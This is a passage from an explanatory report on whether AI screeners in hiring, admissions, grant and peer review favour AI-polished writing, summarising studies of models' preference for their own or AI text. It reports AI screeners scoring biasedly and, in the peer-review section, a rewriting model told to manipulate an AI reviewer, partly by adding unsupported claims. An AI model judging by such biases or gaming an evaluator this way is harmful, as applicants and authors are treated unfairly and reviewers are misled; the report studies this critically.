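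Six language models scored each résumé separately. The researchers then compared candidates within an occupation and asked two things of the scores. Validity, in general, is how well a screener's ranking matches applicants' real merit for the purpose. Here it is the share of unequal pairs in which the stronger candidate scored higher:

Validity = pairs in which the stronger candidate scores higher ÷ all pairs with a known stronger candidate

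The flip rate covers 1,000 comparisons between an original pair and the same pair in another form:

Flip rate = comparisons in which the order of the two candidates changes ÷ all comparisons

| Screener | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.644 | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.611 | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.576 | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 37.7% |
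| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.551 | 28.5% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.488 | 4.0% |
| TF-IDF (word matching) | 0.476 | 5.2% |

The best model, Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs, but almost 30% of its decisions changed when the presentation changed. The two word-matching programs hardly ever changed their decisions, but Chen and Xiao caution against concluding much from this, because the rewrites were designed to keep many of the phrases that such programs look for.

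These flips show instability, not a preference for polish. The formula compares two candidates in the same form, either both plain or both polished, so neither has an advantage in presentation. A flip can even correct a mistake. A change from a tie to a one-point lead also counts as a flip.

Only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, has a published breakdown by type of change. Its rankings flipped in 47.2% of comparisons with layout damaged by bad file conversion, 40.4% with AI polish, 38.0% with text in paragraphs and 25.2% with extra words.

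Weak models also flip because they score partly at random. A screener that scored entirely at random would have a validity of about 0.5 and flip about half the time, and Gemma-2-2B is not far from that. All six models are small and date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the systems that employers can buy in late 2026. Prompt format also affected the results. When the researchers used the chat format that Llama-3.1-8B was trained on, its validity rose from 0.622 to 0.781 and its flip rate fell from 35.7% to 29.6%.

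Castleman and colleagues tested validity on larger models. They took 186 job adverts and generated a résumé for each that met every requirement. Then they made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications. The screener could choose a candidate or abstain. They score it on two measures:

Criterion validity = unequal pairs in which it picks the stronger candidate ÷ all unequal pairs

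Discriminant validity = equal pairs in which it abstains ÷ all equal pairs

When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger one in 87% of pairs if Claude had generated the résumés and 93% if Gemini had. Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 44% and 50%, respectively. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger one in 99% of pairs. Most models' errors were abstentions, not choices of the weaker candidate.

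An audit needs to measure both how often a screener abstains when candidates are equally qualified and how often it picks the stronger candidate when they are not. On real software engineers' résumés that the researchers had collected from Reddit and edited, Llama 3.3 70B abstained in 98% of equal pairs but picked the stronger candidate in only 43% of unequal pairs. It mostly abstained whether or not the candidates were equally qualified. A screener that fails to notice any differences between applications could pass a test for polish in the same way.

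The pairs of equal candidates in this study differed in wording and in signs of race or gender, so they do not measure the effect of polish alone. A tester could adapt them by removing the demographic signs and making one version plain and the other polished. Some models' outputs included "better formatting" as a reason for choosing between equal candidates when the formatting was similar, so the tester should count decisions and not rely on the stated reasons.

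### Testing a system from outside

As Pagan and colleagues point out, an employer cannot find a preference for polish in its old hiring records because it does not know which applicants used which tool. Someone has to run a test, and an outsider can do part of the work without the employer's help. Castleman and colleagues' method needs only a job advert, from which the tester generates candidates whose order of merit is known. Pagan and colleagues sent their letters to the models through public interfaces that anyone can pay to use.

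Such a test examines only the model, but an employer's screener also has its own prompt, criteria and threshold. Roy and colleagues argue that an audit should cover the whole configured system. A tester can get closer to that by signing up for an employer account with the vendor, as Privacy International did with free trials. The test then includes the vendor's prompt and scoring, but not the changes a particular employer has made.

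The remaining option is to apply for real jobs. Researchers have long used correspondence studies, in which they send invented applications to employers, to detect discrimination by human recruiters. To test the effect of polish, the tester would write matched applications and decide at random which vacancies receive the polished version. This tests the whole screening process, including any human who looks at the results. It also deceives employers and can waste recruiters' time, and the tester can't tell from a rejection whether the screener or a person made the decision.

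Testing from outside also takes many more applications, because one applicant cannot easily send the same employer two versions of a CV, so the tester loses the benefit of pairing. With the pass rates in the invented example, 30% for plain and 40% for polished, a paired test needs about 155 applicants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An unpaired test needs about 355 applications of each kind. Outside audits are possible, and Castleman and colleagues cite audits of LinkedIn's candidate search and of tools that predict personality. But an auditor with access to the employer's system, perhaps one already there for a legally required bias audit, could run the paired test in an afternoon on the settings that applicants face.

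## Do screeners prefer AI-written résumés, and why?

Language models from 2024 strongly preferred AI-written résumé summaries, at least when they saw only two short summaries of the same person and had to pick one. In a test with whole applications, newer models reacted much less to which AI tool wrote them, but nobody in that test applied without AI. For people like Nell, the most detailed evidence is still Xu and colleagues' experiment on the older models.

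### Nine models and 2,245 résumés

Xu and colleagues used résumés from job seekers in 24 occupational fields, including teachers, chefs and engineers. Nine models each wrote a new summary for the top of every résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the applicant's and named the stronger candidate. It could answer only "A" or "B", not a tie. The instruction mentioned a job position but did not describe one.

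After adjustment for measured differences in style, the six most capable models preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, equivalent to a split of about 91 to 9. The three smallest models had a weak preference or none.

The table shows the gap for each model in percentage points, calculated from the published regression coefficients. The right-hand column comes from a second version of the experiment, in which the model revised the applicant's summary instead of writing a new one.

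| Screener | Gap with a new summary | Gap with a revised summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 26 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 12 | 3 |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | −1 | −6 |

Other accounts tend to report these gaps as rates. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), a press release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business at Xu's own university, does this. Pagan and colleagues also write that the models favoured their own résumés 67% to 82% of the time. A model that picked its own text 82% of the time would have a gap of only 64 points, so both accounts understate the finding.

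The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. Xu and colleagues reported a range of 68% to 92% in an October 2025 conference abstract, and a 94 to 6 split for GPT-4o in an earlier draft.

Some of the applicants' summaries were so short or so long that most recruiters would probably prefer the AI version. The shortest had three words and the longest had 1,216, while the models were instructed to write between 30 and 80. The regression includes word count, but that may not fully correct for such extreme cases.

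### When the model only revises

The right-hand column, which covers revised summaries, is closer to Paula's case, because a new summary can also add facts that the applicant's own left out. With revised summaries, the preference shrank but remained large, at 47 to 69 points for the six most capable models. GPT-4o's preference fell the most, from a 91–9 split to about 74–26. The lack of added facts presumably explains part of that fall. A revised summary also stays closer to the applicant's own words, so the two versions differ less.

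Without the adjustment for style, some models still had gaps above 90 points, and that raw gap is closer to what Nell loses.

Xu and colleagues print one applicant's summary alongside all nine revisions. The applicant wrote, "Dedicated, Driven, and Dynamic with over 20 years of customer service expertise." Qwen 2.5-72B changed only the capitalization, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept the three adjectives. GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B replaced them with stock phrases such as "Results-driven professional".

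The three models that edited heavily all have larger gaps than the three that edited lightly. One example cannot establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if a screener responds to the amount of polish. It would also fit a preference for exaggeration, which may account for some of the remaining preference. The applicant claimed to be motivated to maintain customer satisfaction, and LLaMA 3.3-70B changed this to "exceptional customer satisfaction".

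### Its own writing, or any AI's?

Xu and colleagues call the effect self-preference, but their comparison of AI summaries with applicants' own cannot show that, because no model judged another model's summaries against human ones. GPT-4o may favour competent AI prose from any model, not just its own.

In a second, more informative set of comparisons, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B each compared their own new summaries with those of the other two. DeepSeek picked its own 84% of the time against LLaMA and 64% against GPT-4o. GPT-4o picked its own 73% of the time against LLaMA, but only 31% against DeepSeek. After the adjustment for style, DeepSeek still preferred its own text by 15.5 points over LLaMA's and 12 points over GPT-4o's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's text to its own by about 18 points. The other gaps were too small to distinguish from zero.

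With human raters' choices as the standard of quality, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's either. The raters saw each applicant's full résumé, scored both summaries for clarity, fluency, coherence, conciseness and overall quality, and chose the better one. LLaMA's estimated preference for its own text over GPT-4o's was 12.9 points, with a 95% interval from −22 to 47, which replaces the one-point interval in an earlier version of the paper. The samples were so small that a moderate bias could easily have gone undetected.

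The three models largely agreed that GPT-4o's revised summaries were the weakest. DeepSeek preferred its own revisions to GPT-4o's by 23 points, and LLaMA preferred its own to GPT-4o's by 33. GPT-4o also preferred the other models' revisions to its own, LLaMA's by 25 points and DeepSeek's by 21. Shared taste explains this better than self-preference does. DeepSeek and LLaMA were the only pair in which each model preferred its own revisions to the other's, by about 8 and 6 points respectively.

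If that pattern holds more widely, Paula does not need to guess which model the employer uses.

### The same preference outside hiring

Laurito and colleagues published a similar finding in July 2025, a month before Xu and colleagues wrote their first version. They gave models two texts about the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item the model would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They also showed pairs of texts to 13 human research assistants, who did not know which text came from a model.

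| Item | Writer of the AI text | Models choosing the AI text | People choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The researchers count as bias only the part of the models' preference that people do not share. That is 53 points for GPT-4's product adverts but only 12 for its film summaries, and there is none for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human comparison is weak because only about six people judged each kind of item. They could also say they had no preference, an option the models' instructions did not offer.

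The three tests varied in how well they controlled content. For the products, GPT-4 listed the features in the human advert and the models wrote new adverts from that list, so both versions should have contained much the same facts. For the films, the models received only a title and a year and had to supply the plot themselves. The product test is therefore the best comparison for polish, and it also produced the largest difference between models and people.

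Models judged text from other models as well as their own. They preferred AI-written product adverts overall, though the preference was weaker for adverts written by GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. This is consistent with the preference that models shared in the résumé experiment.

The order of the texts may have hidden some of the preference for AI text. GPT-4 chose the first film 73% of the time, so the researchers tested each pair in both orders, but they point out that this does not fully solve the problem. If a model picks the first item in 80% of cases regardless of the text, and picks the AI text in 90% of the rest, it will choose AI text only 58% of the time overall.

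### The simulated shortlists

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in the same 24 occupational fields, with 30 runs in each, to estimate how the bias would affect hiring. Each run included two summaries of each of five people, one written by the applicant and one by the screening model. The screening model, which was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA 3.3-70B, then picked four of the ten summaries for interview. An unbiased model would pick two of each kind on average, so every summary would have a 40% chance of being picked.

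The models picked more AI-written summaries than human-written ones in every field. The difference was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automobile work. The paper reports that, averaged over the three models, candidates who used the screening model to write their summaries were "23% to 60% more likely" to make the shortlist.

In ordinary English, "60% more likely" is a ratio: a 16% chance instead of 10%, for example. Here the figure is almost certainly a gap in percentage points. The chart behind it plots "self-preference bias", which the paper defines as one selection rate minus the other. However, the paper gives no separate formula for the simulation, so the gap could also be between the two groups' shares of the four places. The choice matters a good deal:

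| What the figure would mean | At the low end, 23 | At the high end, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the chance of a place | 51.5% for AI, 28.5% for human | 70% for AI, 10% for human |
| Gap in the share of the four places | 49% for AI, 31% for human | 64% for AI, 16% for human |
| Ratio of the two chances | 44% for AI, 36% for human | 49% for AI, 31% for human |

The percentages in the table are the chance that a given summary makes the shortlist. Under the paper's own definition, used in the first row, AI-written summaries in the worst-affected field were seven times as likely to be shortlisted as human-written ones. The phrase "60% more likely" badly understates that difference.

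The simulation is more realistic than a choice between two versions of one person, because the five people in each pool had different careers. A screener that judged only careers could have picked both summaries of the two best candidates. But the prompt called for the best fit "for the role" without naming one, so the model had little basis for judging careers. The AI summaries were also newly written, so they could include facts missing from the applicant's own. Half of every pool had used exactly the same model as the employer, which is unlikely in a real applicant pool.

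### Whole applications and newer models

A forced choice shows how consistently a screener prefers one text, but not how strongly. Suppose a screener would score Paula's application 7.1 out of 10 and Nell's 7.0. Forced to choose, it may pick Paula almost every time, giving a split of 91 to 9 or wider. But one more year of experience for Nell could easily outweigh a tenth of a point. The 82-point gap therefore can't be converted into points on a screener's scale or compared with the value of a qualification.

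The summary is also the part of a résumé where style can matter most. Employers' screeners usually also see the jobs, dates and skills below it. Pagan and colleagues measured how much difference the extra information makes, using AI-written cover letters and nine screening models. Most of the models date from 2025 or 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model scored the same candidates from 1 to 10, once from the letter alone and once from the letter and CV together.

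When the screeners saw only the letter, the most favoured writing tool gained 0.45 points over the average tool. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain was 0.12, and the facts about the candidate determined most of the score. The screeners also agreed much less about which tool had written the best letter for a candidate, with the average correlation between their rankings falling from 0.63 to 0.27, but they agreed on the quality of the candidates as closely as before.

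Self-preference was small too. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the most, scoring its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates. GPT-5-mini followed with 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 0.14, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had essentially none. By comparison, well-matched and moderately matched candidates differed by an average of 2.25 points when the models saw only the CV. The self-preference figures also include scoring tendencies the screeners shared. The nine screeners as a group scored DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters 0.10 points above average, so only about 0.12 points of its self-preference were specific to DeepSeek.

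A tenth of a point can still decide who gets an interview when candidates' scores are close, and the worst combination of tools displaced about two strong candidates in 25. The losing tool in that case was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run for free on a laptop. It won 36% of its head-to-head comparisons with other tools, counting ties as half, while the best tool won 56%.

The study included no human-written letters, so it cannot show whether the preference for AI over human writing has shrunk in newer models. Pagan and colleagues think applicants who use no AI face a substantially larger gap than those who use a weak tool. That is plausible, but they rely on studies by Xu and colleagues and by Laurito and colleagues, which used models from 2024 or earlier.

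Biases in language models can change quickly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models as résumé screeners, with over 24,000 paired postings per model, to see whether an applicant's apparent race changed the result. OpenAI's models favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and by 2026 they showed no detectable gap. Developers have worked on racial bias for years, and probably much less on bias towards polished writing, so the preference for AI text may not change in the same way. Even so, GPT-4o's 82 points are not a safe estimate for a screener that an employer buys at the end of 2026.

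Evidence on commercial products is more limited. Privacy International's trial of two platforms did not isolate the effect of polished writing. Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, has published a test of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model it uses itself. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had the model rate every combination of 10,800 invented developer profiles and 16 project descriptions.

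The listed facts explained about 90% of the variation in scores. Freelancers lost the most points for having too little experience or no previous work on the platform. The researchers, who all work for Malt, did not vary the polish of the profiles, so their result is not direct evidence about Paula and Nell. It does show that a model in commercial use can base its scores largely on skills and experience when it receives them in structured form.

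### What might cause the preference

Xu and colleagues favour self-recognition as an explanation, meaning that a model can identify text it wrote and scores that text higher. They cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that models such as GPT-4 could distinguish their own output from other text to some degree, and that the models that did this better also preferred their own output more strongly. In the résumé experiment, the two smallest models showed little or no preference for their own summaries, which is consistent with self-recognition because larger models tend to recognise their own text better.

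But the smallest model's choices were close to random. Neither the author nor the style of a summary did much to predict which one it would pick. A model that can hardly tell two summaries apart will have no self-preference, whether or not it recognises its own writing. Xu and colleagues also found that telling models to ignore who wrote the text reduced the bias. But the same instruction told them to focus on the quality of the content, which could have reduced the bias even if the models didn't recognise their own writing.

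They did not test whether the models could recognise their own summaries. Self-recognition does not easily explain why GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. Outside hiring, work by Roytburg and colleagues on questions with known answers suggests that much of what earlier tests measured as self-preference was poor judgement of answers, whichever model wrote them.

Predictable wording could explain more of the pattern. A language model writes by choosing likely next words, so its text tends to be easy for that model to predict, and often for other models too. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that models rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the model had written it.

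This would explain why the models in the résumé experiment seemed to prefer the same kind of writing, and it might also explain why GPT-4o preferred other models' revisions to its own. In the published example, GPT-4o kept much of the applicant's wording, while LLaMA and DeepSeek replaced it with stock phrases that any model could easily predict. Nell's "sorted things out when drops were late" is less predictable than Paula's "resolved late deliveries". However, Xu and colleagues did not report the perplexity of the summaries, so this explanation remains untested for their results.

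Training on human ratings is a third possible explanation. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. If raters reward a confident, well-organised style, the model may learn both to write that way and to score such writing highly. Models from competing companies could then give high scores to similar styles.

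The nine screeners in Pagan and colleagues' study came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and all nine gave higher scores to letters that were longer, used longer words and sounded more assertive. One would expect this from similar training on ratings, but similar training text could also produce it. The human choices in Laurito and colleagues' experiments give mixed support to the ratings explanation. People favoured GPT-4's paper abstracts and film summaries, though less often than the models did, but disliked its product adverts, which the models favoured most. If the models learned their preference from human raters, it now goes well beyond what the people in these experiments preferred. A direct test would compare a model's choices before and after training on ratings, but none of the three studies did this.

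Some of the preference may arise simply because AI tools repeat the job advert. Of the 19 features Pagan and colleagues measured in the letters, similarity to the advert raised scores most when the screener saw only the letter. Its effect was nearly three times that of readability, the next strongest. When the screener also saw the CV, the letter's similarity to the CV mattered as much as its similarity to the advert. Some of the similarity to the advert comes from relevant content, since a letter that mentions the right software will resemble an advert that lists it. But a tool can also increase the similarity by copying the advert's phrases, without adding any facts about the applicant.

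The measured features explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the identity of the writing tool did. Pagan and colleagues conclude that screeners probably do not respond to a hidden "fingerprint" of each tool. This is evidence against some versions of self-recognition, but not all, because a model could recognise its own text by these same features.

Laurito and colleagues also suggest that an apparent preference for AI text may reflect bias against certain people. Human writing sometimes contains signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, and AI prose mostly lacks them, so a screener that reacts badly to those signs would rate AI text higher. The researchers think this bias and a separate preference for AI style probably both contribute, but they cannot tell from their data how much each does.

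## Evidence from admissions, grant review and lending

Outside hiring, the closest tests of whether polish helps come from scientific publishing, where an automated rewrite raises the scores that AI reviewers give a paper. Some universities use AI to score application essays, but the argument that polish raises those scores is based mainly on what the scores are meant to measure. Two large American research funders appear to leave scoring to people, but AI-assisted proposals have still done better at one of them.

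### Essay scores at two universities

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has used software to score the writing in application essays since 2019. The software, Measurement Incorporated's Project Essay Grade, scores each essay from one to four. According to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025), the university chose it because it could assess mechanics, complexity and grammar without evaluating content. Measurement Incorporated trained it on scores from the admissions office's strongest evaluators.

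The university approved its current scoring model in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so it is probably not the kind of language model that employers use. But the university clearly chose to score polish. An earlier report in the student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025), describes the 2022–23 guidelines for application readers. The score reflected word choice, sentence structure, vocabulary, grammar, punctuation and length, among other things. A writing tool can change all of these in seconds without adding any facts about the applicant.

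AI polishing should therefore raise an essay's score, unless the essay would have received a four anyway. Fluent writers have little to gain on such a short scale, but a tool could make a large difference among people whose own writing would get a one or a two.

It is less clear how much a higher score helps. Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrollment, told The Daily Tar Heel that the software leaves readers more time for content. Readers can override the score, she said, and the university does not use it to make a first cut. But it may count for more in close cases. In January 2023 the admissions office needed to move 700 North Carolina residents from "admit" to the waitlist or rejection, and another 450 from the waitlist to rejection. In presentations, the office told readers to pay attention to the computer's essay scores, along with activities and personal qualities, when reversing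 decisions, The Daily Tar Heel reported.

Virginia Tech uses a language model to score application essays. Two people used to score each essay, but since the 2025–26 admissions cycle one person and one AI reader have scored it, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025). If their scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay. When both readers were human, the university called in a third only if the scores differed by more than four points. Staff still make every admission decision.

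Gecker reported that the university expected to save at least 8,000 hours of reading. Each applicant writes four short essays, and a human reader spends about two minutes on each essay. The model can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour.

The effect of any preference for polish would depend on how Virginia Tech uses the AI score, which it says is meant to confirm the human score. If that means the human score stands when the two are close, the model matters only when the scores are far apart. Suppose a human reader gives both Nell and Paula an 8, while the model gives Nell a 5 and Paula a 9. Paula keeps her 8, and Nell's essay goes to a second person, who might raise or lower her score. A biased model would then mainly send more plain essays to a second person, which seems fairly harmless. If the university instead averages the two scores when they are close, the model could change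 an applicant's result by as much as one point without a second person reading the essay.

Results from résumé tests may not apply to either university, because these two systems were trained on essays the universities had received. If evaluators rewarded fluent writing when applicants wrote for themselves, the software would have learned to reward it too, and would continue to do so after some applicants began using AI tools to write fluently.

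Virginia Tech's researchers tested their model for accuracy and fairness, but the university's FAQs give no results and do not mention AI-polished essays. UNC could easily run a paired test on the essays it received before ChatGPT.

Other universities are trying tools that summarise essays instead of scoring them. Stony Brook University in New York has tested one that picks out details an admissions officer should consider, such as an illness or a parent's death, according to Gecker. Slate, a widely sold admissions platform, has a similar feature. A summary replaces the applicant's wording with the model's, so Nell's essay and Paula's might reach the reader in much the same prose. But the model also selects what to include, and it could miss a hardship that an applicant mentions only in passing.

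Nobody seems to know how many universities do any of this. The Daily Tar Heel cited a figure of 17% for American universities using AI in admissions, which could include those whose tools only read transcripts. In September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to find out how widely colleges use AI to choose students and award their own scholarships, and how they check that the results are accurate and impartial. The committee's letter mentions reports that some institutions use AI to make final admissions decisions, or are considering it. A preference for polish would matter much more at those institutions than at Virginia Tech. The same month, the advocacy group Student Defense published a report that lists bias among the risks of AI in higher education. The report urges college leaders to ask, before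 they adopt a tool, whether they are being transparent (Sanchez, 2026, *Student Protections Haven’t Kept Up With Higher Ed’s Adoption of AI*).

### When the model can see that an applicant is poor

A language model might also favour poorer applicants, which could offset some of what they lose by writing without an AI tool. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) found such a preference in simulated college admissions. They invented 30,000 applicants, using published statistics to make the relationships between grades, test scores and family income roughly realistic. They then had four small open models act as admissions committees at 60 American institutions and answer "admit" or "reject".

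Each profile stated whether the applicant qualified for a fee waiver, which exempts low-income students from paying to apply. With academic performance and other features held constant, a waiver multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.86 and 5.87, depending on the model. An applicant with a 20% chance of admission without a waiver would have a 32% to 59% chance with one. Moving up one fifth of the academic ranking multiplied the odds by 2.45 to 3.83, so the waiver's effect was comparable to that of a substantial difference in grades and test scores. The models also favoured students whose parents had not been to college.

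The size of the preference depended on the prompt. When the researchers stated the institution's exact acceptance rate, the multiplier for a fee waiver rose to 4.15 for Gemma 2 and 2.42 for Mistral, but fell to 1.59 for Qwen 2. Asking the models to justify their decisions generally weakened the preference without reversing it. Llama 3.1 rejected almost everyone until the researchers asked for reasons, then admitted applicants at plausible rates.

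These results don't show how polish affects admission, because the profiles contained no essays. They are also less reassuring for Nell than they might seem, because the models favoured poorer applicants only when the profile stated their circumstances outright. When a profile only hinted at those circumstances, the models slightly favoured better-off applicants. Each step up in average neighbourhood income, on a five-step scale, raised the odds of admission by 3% to 8%, and applicants from state schools did slightly worse than those from private schools.

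Plain or awkward prose is a hint of this second kind. Laurito and colleagues suspected that models mark down writing that shows signs of the writer's class, and a model could do that while also favouring applicants with a fee waiver. If a university showed its model both the waiver and the essay, the two effects might partly cancel for students with a waiver, but not for someone with neither a waiver nor a writing tool. Nell's job application would not normally contain anything like a fee waiver.

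### AI-assisted grant proposals

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied the proposals that researchers at two large universities submitted to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or the National Science Foundation (NSF) for projects starting between 2021 and 2025. These two federal agencies fund much of America's university research. Rejected proposals are usually confidential, so few outsiders have been able to compare them with successful ones.

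The researchers estimated AI use from the wording of each proposal's abstract. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021 and recorded which words became more or less common. They used these changes to estimate what share of the sentences in a newer abstract a language model had modified. The estimates clustered near zero and around 10% to 15%.

At NIH, proposals at the 75th percentile of estimated AI use were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those at the 25th. At NSF, the researchers found no statistically significant link. They conclude that the effect depends strongly on the agency, but a significant result at one agency and a non-significant result at the other do not establish that the effect differs between them. The NSF estimate could be less precise.

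Qian and colleagues compared each scientist's proposals with one another, so lasting differences in talent or writing style cannot explain the NIH result. Differences between a scientist's own proposals still could, because a scientist might, for example, use AI more on safer projects or on the proposals that get the most preparation.

The applications probably differed in content as well as wording, unlike Paula's and Nell's, which report identical work. At both agencies, abstracts with more AI use were more similar to projects that the same agency had funded the year before. Removing promotional words from the analysis hardly changed the estimates of AI use, so the method was not just detecting promotional language.

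The study also did not test AI screeners. Qian said in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* that, to the team's knowledge, both agencies rely on human peer review. Qian could only speculate about why NIH reviewers favored the AI-assisted proposals. Reviewers may reward modest, workable projects that will produce several papers, and AI drafting may help a proposal fit this template.

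The NIH result counts against the assumption, made by some critics of AI screeners, that returning decisions to people would remove the advantage of AI-assisted writing. The reviewers didn't necessarily make a mistake, since NIH awards with more AI use led to about 5% more publications, though not to detectably more highly cited ones.

NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicants' original work. NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI. If AI drafting improves the chance of NIH funding, scientists who interpret NIH's rule strictly may lose funding to those who interpret it loosely.

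### Rewriting papers for AI reviewers

Artificial intelligence conferences have given language models a larger role in review. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,800 reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which allows reviewers to use language models. A detection tool classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. ICLR also uses language models to screen papers before review, much as employers use them to screen applications. Another large conference, AAAI, supplied AI-written reviews alongside human ones in 2026.

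A funder that promises human review could still have some applications read by AI without knowing it. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning let authors choose whether their reviewers could use AI. The organisers hid watermarks in the papers and found that reviewers who had agreed not to use AI had done so in about 1% of all reviews. They rejected 497 papers as a result.

Baumann and colleagues tested whether rewriting a paper with AI raises its score from an AI reviewer. They had an AI reviewer assess 60 randomly chosen ICLR papers, gave each paper and its review to a second language model to rewrite, and then had the AI reviewer assess the new version. They repeated this for all 24 combinations of four rewriting instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. The average score rose by 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise was statistically significant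 in nearly every combination. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents and involved no new experiments.

This is good evidence that authors can raise an AI reviewer's score with little effort, but it does not isolate the effect of polish. The rewriting model had read the reviewer's criticisms and could respond to them, and one of the four instructions told it to try to manipulate the reviewer. Most of the edits were stylistic, such as adding cautious words like "may" and emphatic ones like "robust". Some changed the substance, mostly by adding interpretations that the experiments did not support. In a hiring test, the fact check would have rejected those versions.

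Baumann and colleagues anticipate the objection that rewriting makes papers better. They accept that AI can improve readability and grammar, but reply that these rewrites had no human oversight and targeted the AI reviewer's preferences instead of scientific substance. That answers the objection for the invented interpretations, but is less convincing for sentences that became clearer. Human experts comparing the two versions blind would be the best judges of how many sentences became clearer.

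Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, better isolated the effect of polish by having a language model rephrase human-written papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the content. AI reviewers' scores rose as the model polished more of the text. With 40% of it polished, the average rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10. Papers needed a 6 for acceptance in this simulation, so a quarter of a point could get a borderline paper accepted.

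Li and colleagues also had a model revise papers in response to AI reviews, as Baumann and colleagues did. The three results are in a plausible order, with the smallest gain where the model was supposed to change only the phrasing.

| Test | Could the rewriter see a review? | Average gain, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 40% of text polished | No stated use of reviews | 0.25 |
| Li and colleagues, low-scoring human papers revised | Yes | 0.36 |
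| Baumann and colleagues, random papers rewritten | Yes | 0.45 |

The middle figure probably overstates the effect of revision, because Li and colleagues revised only papers that had scored below 6. Some of those papers had been unlucky in the first round and would have scored higher in a second round without any changes. The papers in the polishing test started from a similarly low average, so the same problem may affect that result, though luck would not easily explain why scores kept rising with the amount of polish. Baumann and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their papers at random.

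The main comparison in *LLM-REVal* has more striking results but is weaker evidence about polish. Li and colleagues took 100 human-written papers and had an AI system write papers from the same keywords. The AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of head-to-head comparisons and the human-written one in 26%, with the rest tied. The AI reviewers accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. But the papers shared only a topic, not ideas or methods, and the AI system had predicted its results instead of running the experiments.

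Human judges did not share this preference. Li and colleagues showed them the 15 pairs in which the AI paper scored furthest above the human paper. The judges rated the human paper better 57% of the time and the AI paper better 33% of the time. Because these were the most extreme pairs, these results may exaggerate how often people and AI reviewers disagree.

Style might still explain much of the AI papers' lead. They averaged 6.21 and the human papers 5.94, a gap of 0.28 before rounding. That is close to the quarter-point gain from polishing alone, but the two figures come from different comparisons, so the match could be a coincidence.

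The polishing test compares human writing with and without AI, which Pagan and colleagues' hiring study did not. The gain from polishing is about twice the advantage they found for the best AI tool over an average one when the screener also saw a CV. However, a quarter of a point may not mean the same from a paper reviewer as from a résumé screener, and a paper contains far more prose than a job application.

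The features associated with high scores also vary between fields. The AI-written papers were shorter than the human ones, whereas Pagan and colleagues' screeners gave higher scores to longer letters. The AI papers also used a wider range of words for their length, although this may be partly because shorter texts repeat fewer words. Telling a screener to ignore length could therefore help in one field and do nothing in another.

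Tone may also affect scores. Among the human-written papers, those whose abstracts had more words about subjects such as risk, bias and limitations tended to score lower. Among the AI-written papers, scores rose with the number of such words, and the abstracts stayed positive in tone. Li and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers penalise negative framing of these subjects. If so, people who describe problems bluntly lose points they could have kept by using an AI tool to rephrase their text. But the papers also differed in subject and quality, so this is only a correlation.

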